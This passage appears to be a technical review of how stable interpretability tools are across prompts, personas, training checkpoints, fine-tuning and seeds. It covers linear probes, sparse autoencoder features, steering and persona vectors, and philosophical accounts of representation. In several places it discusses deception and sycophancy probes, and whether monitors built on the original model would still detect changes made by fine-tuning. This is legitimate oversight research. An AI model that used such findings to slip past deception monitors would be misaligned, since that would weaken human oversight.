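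Transfer between personas is also incomplete. When a probe trained on one non-assistant persona was tested on another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the tested persona's utilities, but 0.67 with the training persona's. With the total number of tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation on a new persona rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. The abstract of the ICML version of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the preference representation "largely shared across personas". The revised paper claims only that some preference information transfers, which these results support better.

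Personas can also help make a probe more stable. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, prompted Llama 3.2 3B to play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They found the directions along which the characters' average activations varied most, then trained deception probes only on each activation's position along the top three directions. They did the same for sycophancy.

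Across ten datasets, these probes transferred better than probes on the full activations for most pairs of datasets, though they sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Some of the gain may not come from the personas, because restricting a probe to a few dimensions can improve transfer by itself, as it did for Cho and colleagues. The sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 examples. With 40 examples, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08, so small differences between individual pairs could be due to chance.

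These personas all came from prompts. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadistic persona, the probes barely transferred. The assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. The poor transfer may reflect the size of the model, the kind of training or the persona itself, so it is unclear whether training changes a direction where prompting doesn't. The strong results for prompted personas came from Gemma, a much smaller model, and in Llama 3.1 8B the original model's probe did transfer to eleven characters that other researchers had created by fine-tuning.

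## Testing across training runs

Unlike a new prompt or persona, further training changes a model's weights. The method for comparing directions across training runs depends on what differs between the runs. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and the seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the starting weights.

| What differs between the runs | Do the runs share coordinates? | How to compare directions |
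|---|---|---|
| Only the SAE, with the language model fixed | Yes | Cosine between decoder vectors |
| The stage of training (two checkpoints, or before and after fine-tuning) | Roughly, but they can drift | Raw cosine, then cosine after alignment |
| The seed of the language model | No | Cosine after alignment only |

For two checkpoints, the raw cosine helps predict whether an old probe or steering vector will work unchanged, and the aligned cosine helps determine whether the model has kept the feature in some form.

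### Matching the entries of two SAEs

An SAE's entries have no fixed order, so entry 17 in one run has no connection to entry 17 in another. Researchers therefore pair entries by the cosine between their decoder vectors. Many-to-one matching pairs each entry with the closest one in the other SAE, so several entries can share a match. One-to-one matching uses every entry once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total cosine.

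Suppose one run learns directions at 0° and 20° in a plane, and another learns directions at 10° and 100°. Under many-to-one matching, both of the first run's directions match the one at 10°, with a cosine of 0.98. Under one-to-one matching, the direction at 20° has to pair with the one at 100°, with a cosine of only 0.17. The match rate is therefore 100% under many-to-one matching and 50% under one-to-one matching.

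Each entry's best match is the highest of thousands of cosines, which raises the chance baseline. For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match has a cosine of about 0.14. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, which is far above chance but still allows matched directions to be up to 46° apart.

The SAEs also need different starting weights. Gemma Scope is Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that its developers told them every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Matches between these SAEs may partly reflect that shared seed.

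### Two headline rates

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the seed. They matched the entries of two SAEs one-to-one, once by decoder vectors and once by encoder vectors, and counted an entry as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 131,000 entries on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their entries. Two SAEs with 32,768 entries on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M shared 42%.

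Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's entries had no match in any of the other eight. If every entry had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% would have had no match, so some entries are evidently much easier to find again than others. At least some of the unmatched entries were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test rated that explanation highly, but the entry's closest counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10.

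In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For every entry in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that entry's. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half of the entries were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%.

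It would be a mistake to read 30% and 75% as conflicting estimates of one quantity, because the studies differ in several ways:

- Paulo and Belrose required the encoder vectors to match as well as the decoder vectors.
- The Llama SAEs had eight times as many entries as the GPT-2 ones.
- The Llama SAEs reconstructed a feedforward layer, and the GPT-2 ones reconstructed the residual stream.
- The language models themselves differ in size and training.

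The matching rule is a less likely explanation, because the matched entries overlapped by 98% when Gerasimov and colleagues switched from many-to-one to one-to-one matching. The studies are most comparable on Pythia 160M with 32,768 entries, where Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of entries at layer 7 were stable. Their average reappearance rate must therefore be at least 54%, compared with 42% for Paulo and Belrose. Some of the remaining gap could come from the encoder requirement or the choice of layer.

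Each study also trained all its SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so neither rate includes the effect of training on different text.

### How the type of SAE affects stability

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active entries, than for TopK SAEs, which keep the k strongest entries at each token and set the rest to zero. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same and measured the trade-off that comes with the extra stability.

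| SAE type (GPT-2, layer 7) | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Unstable entries | Stable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU (learned threshold for each entry) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |

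The L1 SAE with 91 active entries per token explains about as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, and its entries are much more stable, but it needs almost three times as many. All the SAEs in the table were trained on the same model's activations, so the model alone can't explain a low match rate.

Increasing k made TopK SAEs less stable in both studies, and longer training made them more stable. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

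The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports the same trend, with matches for 91.8% of entries in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. However, the largest dictionary also had twice as many active entries. Gerasimov and colleagues got mixed results when they quadrupled the dictionary size. The unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

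### What the stable entries do

To compare the two groups' importance, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off either N stable entries or 4N unstable ones. The larger number more than compensates for unstable entries being active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Even so, removing the unstable entries barely changed the variance explained, while removing the stable ones lowered it substantially. The effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions followed the same pattern.

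Stable entries therefore account for most of what the SAE reconstructs. But these figures are averages over all tokens, so an entry that matters a great deal in a few rare texts would hardly affect them.

Stable and unstable entries also differ in content. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatic explanations for unstable entries and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable entries and 32.0% for stable ones. Unstable entries often respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable ones more often respond to how words function in a sentence.

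SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few entries that were stable across training runs, but automatic explanations of the entries could still score highly. This control shows why reappearance is worth measuring alongside explanation scores.

### Two sets of directions for one plane

As the earlier example of dense latents showed, an entry can fail to reappear even when the new SAE covers the same part of the space. Suppose the activations vary in a plane, and one run learns three directions 120° apart:

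a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Another run learns three directions halfway between them:

b₁ = (0.5, 0.87), b₂ = (−1, 0), b₃ = (0.5, −0.87)

Each direction's highest cosine similarity with the other set is 0.5, so no directions match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the whole plane, so both principal angles are 0°. The SAEs can also reconstruct exactly the same activations. For the activation (1, 0), the first uses a₁ with strength 1, and the second uses b₁ and b₃ with strength 1 each.

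The sign of the cosine matters because SAE entries can't have negative strength. The vector b₂ is the exact opposite of a₁, so it can't replace a₁. The threshold matters too, because a threshold of 0.7 would count the vectors in the dense-latent example as matches even though they are 45° apart, with a cosine of 0.707.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in real SAEs has this form. They measured effective rank, which is roughly how many dimensions a set of vectors fills. For unstable decoder vectors, it was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable ones. The leading directions of one run's unstable vectors also explained another run's unstable vectors almost as well as those of the first run.

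That overlap has to be compared with chance, because these subspaces are large. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain 60% of a typical vector's squared length. In a second, more convincing experiment, the team trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable entries from their decoder vectors alone. It did about as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed entries and false alarms, was about 0.7, whereas guessing would give about 0.2 at best. Unstable entries therefore occupy a recognisable region of the space in every run.

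The team also built artificial activations from 100 known features, 80 with independent directions and 20 confined to one plane. Across SAEs trained with different seeds, the independent features reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can cause instability but, as the team acknowledges, it doesn't show that the mechanism explains every unstable entry in GPT-2.

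The runs in *Invariant Atoms* shared a starting point, which may help explain why their individual vectors matched more closely. A common start could have led the runs to the same one of several equally good solutions. The vectors didn't match simply because they had barely moved, since their cosine with the starting point was only 0.29 to 0.34 by the end.

### A steadier dictionary from several runs

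If some entries reappear in nearly every run, a researcher can build a dictionary from them. Gerasimov and colleagues did so in four steps:

1. Collect the decoder vectors from several SAEs with different seeds.
2. Go through them in order and drop any vector with a cosine of 0.7 or more with one already kept.
3. Estimate how often each remaining vector reappears across the runs, and keep the 16,384 most frequent.
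4. Use these to start a new SAE, and train it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and its explanations scored higher on average (0.850 versus 0.818). It did slightly worse on two of the four benchmark measures. An SAE built from the least frequent vectors performed worse than one started at random and trained for the same number of tokens.

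The method therefore avoids the loss of reconstruction that came with the L1 penalty, but it requires training several SAEs first. The final training step also slightly weakens the selection, since some entries drifted towards directions that reappear less often. Comparing two dictionaries built this way from separate sets of runs would show how reproducible the procedure is.

### Checkpoints of one model

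Directions move during training even after a model's performance has levelled off. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the probe subspaces of successive BERT checkpoints and found angles of around 45° while the model was learning fastest, between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Near the end of training, the angles were still 5° to 20°. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that the angle fell to about 20° in Pythia models, which generate text as current language models do. These figures don't show how far apart an early and a final checkpoint are, because small turns can add up, as when nine turns of 10° in the same direction make 90°.

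*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) makes that longer comparison. The researchers studied four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) at 17 public checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. At each checkpoint, the model continued texts about a character who had the trait and about one who did not. A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or failed to show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the difference of means between the two remaining sets.

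Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed even earlier, because the method can't find them until the model writes coherent text. The traits developed at different rates. Steering towards evil had reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

Early vectors also steered the finished chat model, and later ones steered it more strongly. The cosine between the earliest vectors and their final versions was about 0.3, an angle of 73°. If only the component along the final direction mattered, an early vector would have about 30% of the final vector's effect at equal strength, which could be enough to detect. The paper's conclusion that "the same direction persists across all alignment stages" is too strong, because the vectors keep some of their effect while their direction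 changes considerably.

Some of that change may be noise. Each vector came from at most 100 continuations per side, and early checkpoints often failed the filter. A split-half ceiling at each checkpoint would show how much of the gap between 0.3 and 1 is real change in direction.

The results were similar in a second model, Apertus 8B, except that evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version. A safety team therefore can't assume that a vector from early pretraining will work on the finished model, even when vectors for other traits from the same checkpoint do.

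An SAE can fail across checkpoints where steering still partly works. McCann compared step 3,000 of a Pythia-70m run with its final step, 143,000. An SAE trained on one checkpoint did worse than a constant guess when applied to the other, with an explained variance of −0.86. Fitting a rotation between the checkpoints raised this to 0.73, compared with 0.91 on the SAE's own checkpoint. McCann's figure for the size of the rotation implies an average cosine of about 0.72 between a coordinate axis and its rotated image. A steering vector might still work after a rotation of that size, but an SAE has to read thousands of directions correctly at once. These results come from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, so they may not be typical.

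### Before and after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) studied how such corrections change the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Prasanth K subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's activations on the same text, trained an SAE on the differences, and compared its decoder vectors with those in Gemma Scope.

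The average best cosine was 0.071, and the average principal angle between 256-dimensional subspaces was 74°. Prasanth K concludes that fine-tuning uses a geometrically separate part of the space, which tools built for the original model may not detect. But the paper gives the chance value of the best cosine as about 0, which is correct only for a single pair of random vectors. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.066, and random 256-dimensional subspaces would have an average angle of about 77°. The two dictionaries are therefore about as similar as unrelated ones, or slightly more so, and these results give no evidence that fine-tuning avoids the original directions.

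Even that result is hard to interpret without knowing how well two SAEs trained on the original model would match. Prasanth K lists this comparison as a priority for future work. The fine-tuning also did not change the model's answers to test prompts, and the CKA between the original and fine-tuned activations was above 0.93 throughout.

When Gemma Scope's SAEs reconstructed the differences, their errors were larger than the differences themselves. This doesn't show that they have a blind spot either, because they were trained to reconstruct complete activations. A fairer test would apply them to the fine-tuned model's complete activations, as a monitor would. McCann cites earlier work in which SAEs transferred between base and chat models with only light further training.

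None of this shows whether a particular feature kept its direction. A researcher has to fit the same labelled direction before and after fine-tuning to test that. This approach produced the cosine of 0.58 between truth probes in Sturgeon and colleagues' misaligned model, and the evidence that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of ordinary truth.

### Models trained from different seeds

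Angles between feature directions in separately trained models are meaningful only after the researcher has aligned the models. A rotation of the coordinates can bring the cosine for an unchanged feature close to zero, so a raw cosine near zero can't show whether two models share the feature.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found angles above 80° between the probe subspaces of BERT models with different seeds, even though the probes performed about equally well. Random 16-dimensional subspaces of BERT's 768 dimensions would be about 83° apart on average, so this result is close to chance. The subspaces were only about 60° apart when the models had the same starting weights but slightly different training text. The starting weights evidently have a strong influence on which axes a model uses.

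PolyPythias is the largest public set of repeated runs for testing this, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on these models for seven linguistic tasks. Over training, probe accuracy and codelength (the number of bits needed to describe both the probe and its errors) changed in similar ways across seeds. The researchers conclude that the models' activations remain similar across seeds. But the probes show only that similar information is equally easy to read in every run, which would also be true of models that store it along unrelated directions.

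The runs also produce different outputs. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs were clear outliers, with sudden spikes in their training loss. A comparison of only two seeds could easily include such a run.

CKA ignores rotation, but its scores also need a baseline. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), models trained on simple stories had an average CKA of 0.90 between seeds, while two models with random weights scored 0.67.

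### What one rotation recovers

McCann's comparison of nine Pythia-70m models is the most direct test of whether models trained from different seeds differ only by a rotation. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. After a rotation aligned two models' activations, an SAE from one model explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the other's activations, depending on the layer.

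High reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a much smaller model, McCann also gave an SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, and the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the noise's variance. An SAE can therefore do well on another model's activations mainly because the two models' activations are spread out in a similar way.

Comparing the activity of individual entries is a stricter test. McCann ran an SAE from one Pythia model on another model's activations for the same text, and correlated each entry's strength between the two models. Without alignment, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer. After alignment, it was between 0.25 and 0.44, and between 15% and 51% of entries exceeded 0.5. A rotation recovers much of the agreement between seeds, but many entries still respond to different tokens.

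One of McCann's results doesn't fit the rotation account. SAEs trained separately on two model seeds had decoder vectors with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 before any alignment. If the models' axes differed by a random rotation, this average should be close to chance, about 0.16 for a dictionary of this size. McCann suggests that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame, but a decoder also has to write in the model's own coordinates. More likely, the SAEs started with the same decoder vectors and training moved them little. Repeating the comparison with different SAE seeds would settle this.

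### Moving a direction from one model to another

A linear map between two models' activations has to treat steering vectors and probes differently, just as rescaling a coordinate does. Sadeghi and Becker multiply a steering vector δ from model A by the map from A to B:

δ_B = M_A→B δ

The map's constant offset plays no part, because a steering vector is a difference between two activations and the offset cancels. A probe w has to return the same score for B's activation as it did for A's. Replacing A's activation with its estimate from B gives w·(M_B→A h_B + b), so the transferred probe is

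w_B = M_B→Aᵀ w

If the map is a rotation, the two formulas give the same vector. Otherwise, transferring a probe with the steering formula can make a stable feature look unstable.

In McCann's steering experiments, which used no alignment, three difference-of-means vectors from one Pythia model changed another model's predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but he measured only the size of the change in predictions, which can't show that the effect reversed.

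Aligned vectors have worked between models that differ by much more than a random seed. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) used a Procrustes rotation to transfer concept directions from Gemma's SAEs to a Llama chat model. The transferred directions kept much of the effect of vectors computed in Llama itself, though Llama's own vectors worked better. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. Its steering test fits the rotation on some concepts and applies it to others. As a control, it also fits a rotation after shuffling which concept in one model corresponds to which in the other. If the shuffled rotation steered equally well, the match between concepts would not explain the success.

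### Similar outputs with dissimilar activations

If two models give nearly the same answers, it is tempting to assume that their features have the same arrangement, at least after alignment. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, prove that this doesn't follow. They consider models that compute the probability of output y for input x as

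p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. In a language model, f(x) is the final activation before the output, and g(y) is the vector for the token y.

An earlier theorem shows that if two models have exactly equal outputs, and their activations and output vectors both vary in every dimension of the space, then one model's final activations must be an invertible linear transformation of the other's. The transformation need not be a rotation, so even identical outputs don't determine the angle between two features. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every activation f(x) and halving that of every output vector g(y) leaves all probabilities unchanged but alters the angles between directions.

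The guarantee does not hold when outputs are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues measure the difference between outputs by the KL divergence, which is zero only for identical distributions. They show that when there are more possible outputs than dimensions, two models can have an arbitrarily small divergence while their activations are far from any linear map of each other.

For example, suppose a two-dimensional classifier has four labels, and each image's activation has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label's output vector, which has length 10.

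| Label | Position in model A | Position in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 0° |
| Dog | 90° | 180° |
| Truck | 180° | 90° |
| Ship | 270° | 270° |

Both models give the correct label a probability of 0.9999. They differ only in how they rank the almost impossible labels, and the divergence between their outputs is about 0.0005. In model A, one line separates the animals from the vehicles. In model B, the animals lie at opposite ends of one axis and the vehicles at opposite ends of the other, so no linear probe can separate them. Model A therefore has a direction for "animal" and model B does not, even though their outputs are almost identical.

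Nielsen and colleagues simulated a similar construction. As they lengthened the output vectors, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the two sets of activations stayed near 0.001. The correlation would have been 1 if a linear map connected the two sets.

Their example from real training is weaker. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional activations had almost the same test loss, but some clusters of images had swapped places, and the canonical correlation was 0.55. The divergence was about 1.1, so the classifiers' outputs were not close to equal. The example shows that equal performance doesn't imply similar activations, which is less surprising.

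A stricter distance between outputs restores the guarantee. It compares log-probabilities, so disagreements about very unlikely outputs still count. If this distance is at most ε and some technical conditions hold, the dissimilarity between the models is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. Dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.0001 for a model with 4,096 dimensions.

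The counterexamples rely on inputs with one nearly certain answer. Text often allows several plausible next tokens, and two language models with a small divergence must assign similar probabilities to all of them, which leaves less room for rearrangement. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks also learned more similar activations. The theorems don't address which solutions training tends to find, and they cover only the final activations and output vectors. Most probes and steering vectors use middle layers, and Nielsen and colleagues describe comparable theory for those layers as an open problem.

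## When one may say that a model has a representation

Researchers use the phrase "the model represents truth" for different results. Some may use it when a probe worked on a single dataset, and others when changing the activations changed the model's answers. The phrase can stand for at least four claims of increasing strength, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the feature under stated conditions | The probe works on new examples from those conditions, and beats scrambled labels and simple rivals such as text length |
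| One direction reads the feature across a stated range | The same probe works, without refitting, in conditions left out of its training |
| The direction has the same effect across that range | Steering at matched strength changes the output in the same way in every condition |
| The model itself uses the direction | Behaviour changes as predicted when the researcher removes or swaps the values that real inputs produce along the direction |

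### Why each claim needs its own test

Reading a feature from activations is, by itself, weak evidence that the model represents it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that, under a very mild assumption, the activations of a model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. A powerful enough probe could therefore learn the whole task from the activations, just as it could from the text. Success with a linear probe is stronger evidence, because it shows that the information is in a form that is easy to read.

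Being readable in one condition doesn't mean that one direction works in others, as the reversal of truth probes on negated statements showed.

The other two gaps appear even in a network with two hidden units, simplified from an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). The first unit's value is the input x, and the second's is always 0. The output is twice the second unit's value, so it is 0 for every input.

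- The direction (1, 0) reads x perfectly for all inputs, but steering along it never changes the output.
- The direction (0.71, 0.71) also reads x perfectly, apart from a constant factor. Adding one unit of it raises the output by 1.41, whatever the input. Yet the network makes no use of x, since its output never depends on x.

Steering works in the second case because it pushes the second unit to values that no input produces.

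Trained models show similar gaps. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, one direction separated true from false statements in every domain tested, but steering Llama 3.1 8B along such a direction made its factual answers slightly worse. Whether a model uses a direction may also depend on the context, since it could use the direction to answer trivia questions but not in a long conversation.

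### What a failed transfer can mean

If a truth probe trained on trivia fails on mathematics, that alone does not show that the model has no general representation of truth. The researcher should first check that a probe trained on mathematics works there, and that separate halves of the trivia data give nearly the same direction. If both checks succeed, the failure still has at least three possible explanations.

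| Explanation | Probe trained on many subjects, mathematics left out | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The trivia probe missed a shared direction | Works on mathematics | Erasing the shared direction lowers the probe's accuracy on every subject |
| Truth has several directions | Fails | Swapping values along each subject's own direction changes the same behaviour, such as the model's verdict on a statement |
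| The probes track different features | Fails | Each probe drops to chance once the researcher holds a rival property, such as difficulty, constant |

Negation is a clear case of a missed direction, and joint training also recovered a shared component in the work of Cho and colleagues.

The other two explanations are harder to tell apart, because both predict that joint training will fail. They differ in how the rest of the model uses the directions. If truth has one direction for trivia and another for mathematics, moving a statement's activations along its own subject's direction should change whether the model classifies it as true. If instead the trivia probe tracks how obscure a person is and the mathematics probe tracks how many steps a problem has, neither probe should separate right from wrong answers to questions of equal difficulty. The failures that Azizian and colleagues found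 across seven tasks are compatible with either explanation, because the right and wrong answers in their data came from different questions.

A probe's failure on the held-out subject isn't conclusive either, since the training subjects may have been too few or too similar. Liu and colleagues found almost no transfer after training on a single dataset but clear transfer after training on 41.

A probe's direction can also change when the feature's writing vector stays the same. Garg and colleagues show that a probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the writing vectors of the other active features, or it will pick them up too. Suppose a model always writes truth along (1, 0). In one context, the other active feature has the writing vector (0, 1), and the probe that ignores it is (1, 0). In another context, the other feature's writing vector is (1, 1), so the probe has to be (1, −1). The two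 probes are 45° apart. The difference-of-means direction is (1, 0) in both contexts if the other feature is equally common among true and false statements.

A model may store a feature linearly even when every linear probe for it fails. Garg and colleagues consider m features of which at most k are active at once. A nonlinear decoder can recover them all from a number of coordinates proportional to k·log(m/k), but linear probes need a number that grows almost as fast as k². A model could therefore have enough coordinates to store features as directions but too few for linear probes to read them all.

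### Do fixed weights guarantee fixed directions?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that a transformer has to keep each feature's direction the same across contexts. After training, the weights are the same for every prompt. Once an attention head has computed how much to attend to each token, it copies information from those tokens through a fixed matrix. The final layer computes each possible next token's score with a fixed vector. If a feature's direction changed with the context, these components would misread it.

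Their proof has three steps:

1. Call a feature communicable if it occurs in several contexts and one linear readout recovers it in all of them. There is then a vector w such that w·h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c, where h(c) is the activation, f(c) is the feature's value and g is a fixed function.
2. If two contexts have the same feature value, w·h(c) is the same for both. Their activations can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to w.
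3. Everything that the readout receives about the feature thus lies in a subspace that depends on w and not on the context.

The conclusion follows, but the first step assumes most of what a stability test is meant to check, because it requires a single readout to work in every context. Researchers who study truth directions disagree about whether truth has such a readout.

The proof also fixes only the reading vector, so the direction along which the model writes can vary. Suppose w is (1, 0), and the model writes truth along (1, 5) in one context and along (1, −5) in another. The readout recovers truth in both contexts, but the two difference-of-means directions have a cosine of −0.92. A team that compared only those directions would report a near-reversal.

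Fixed weights don't have to use one readout, either. Each layer also has a feedforward part, which is nonlinear and can read different directions in different contexts. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Suppose the activation (a₁, a₂) is (t, 0) in ordinary conversation and (−t, 1) in role-play, so that the truth direction reverses and the second coordinate marks the role-play. No linear probe can sort all four cases, but two neurons with fixed weights can:

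neuron 1 = max(0, a₁ − 2a₂)

neuron 2 = max(0, −a₁ + 2a₂ − 2)

In ordinary conversation, the first neuron is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and the second is always 0. In role-play, the second neuron is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and the first is always 0. Their sum is 1 for every true statement and 0 for every false one in both contexts, so later layers receive a stable signal even though the direction that represents truth changes.

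The argument may also fail because of attention. Which tokens a head attends to depends on the context, so a model could pass on information about whether a statement is true through one head for trivia and another for mathematics, with each head reading a different direction. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features that depend on such routing may not be invariant. They also leave open when a feature occupies one direction and when it needs a larger subspace.

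In one experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network reading the activations in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. With some seeds, the numbers were arranged in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. The team presents this as support for the theorem, since the linear structure became optional once the linear output layer was gone. But ordinary transformers have nonlinear readers in every layer, so the result also suggests that features in the middle layers can take other forms.

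Their evidence from ordinary language models is indirect. They compared each attention head's output for a class name, such as "France", with its outputs for descriptions that avoid the name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". On four datasets, between 86% and 98% of the heads in Llama 3 8B produced outputs for the name that had a higher cosine similarity with descriptions of its own class than with descriptions of other classes. Names and descriptions evidently share something, but a head with a cosine of 0.3 for the right class and 0.2 for the others would pass this test, so the result doesn't establish a fixed direction. When the team used the outputs for the names as a classifier without training, the best head was 84% accurate on six classes of animal and 52% accurate on six emotions.

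The argument is strongest for final-layer features that directly determine the next token. It gives much less reason to expect stability in the middle layers, where most probes for truth or deception are applied.

### What philosophers require of a representation

Philosophers disagree about whether a representation has to take the same form everywhere. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) ties representation to a particular task and proposes three criteria. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform the task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the input. The last criterion is needed to explain errors. If BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a researcher might suggest that it treated "waltzes" as a verb, an explanation that makes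 sense only if an activation can misrepresent a word.

To test whether a model uses information in an activation, Harding would weaken that information, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and check whether performance drops. Nobody knows how the rest of the model decodes the information, so Harding requires the intervention to weaken it for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the model's own decoding. Removing one probe's direction and seeing no effect would not show that the information is unused, because the model may use another direction.

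On this account, a direction that works only for trivia can still represent truth for trivia. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more, because they want to know when a representation of truth counts as belief-like. They have four criteria, each of which a model can meet to some degree:

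- *Accuracy.* The representation is mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence.* It gives consistent answers for negations, combinations and paraphrases of a statement.
- *Uniformity.* The same method of decoding works across subjects.
- *Use.* The model relies on it to produce its output.

A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a model has a representation. Early truth probes were over 80% accurate on statements of common facts, but 40% to 60% accurate on negated ones, even after training on other negated sentences.

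Uniformity is the criterion closest to a stability test. Herrmann and Levinstein count a change of sign between subjects as a change of decoding method, even if the model keeps truth on one axis. They write that a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

They defend uniformity on practical grounds, since a representation that researchers can't locate for a new sentence is of little use. If a theory could predict where to look for each kind of sentence, a method that switched between directions or layers would satisfy the criterion. A model could then come to "have" a representation of truth because the tools improved, even though its weights hadn't changed. That is acceptable if the claim is about what researchers can reliably read, but strange if it is about the model.

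Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria don't settle how to interpret conversations in which factuality scores reverse. They hesitate to require stable beliefs during training. They think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation, but they leave the details open.

Whether concepts in a neural network need a fixed form is an old question. In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky used coffee as an example. Subtracting a network's pattern for an empty cup from its pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee that includes hot liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the pattern for an empty can from the pattern for a can of coffee leaves something closer to ground coffee. Smolensky accepted that the two coffee patterns differ and thought that a family resemblance between them was enough. Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that such patterns can't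 explain why anyone able to think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that people can do this because both thoughts contain the same parts, whereas the parts in Smolensky's account change with context.

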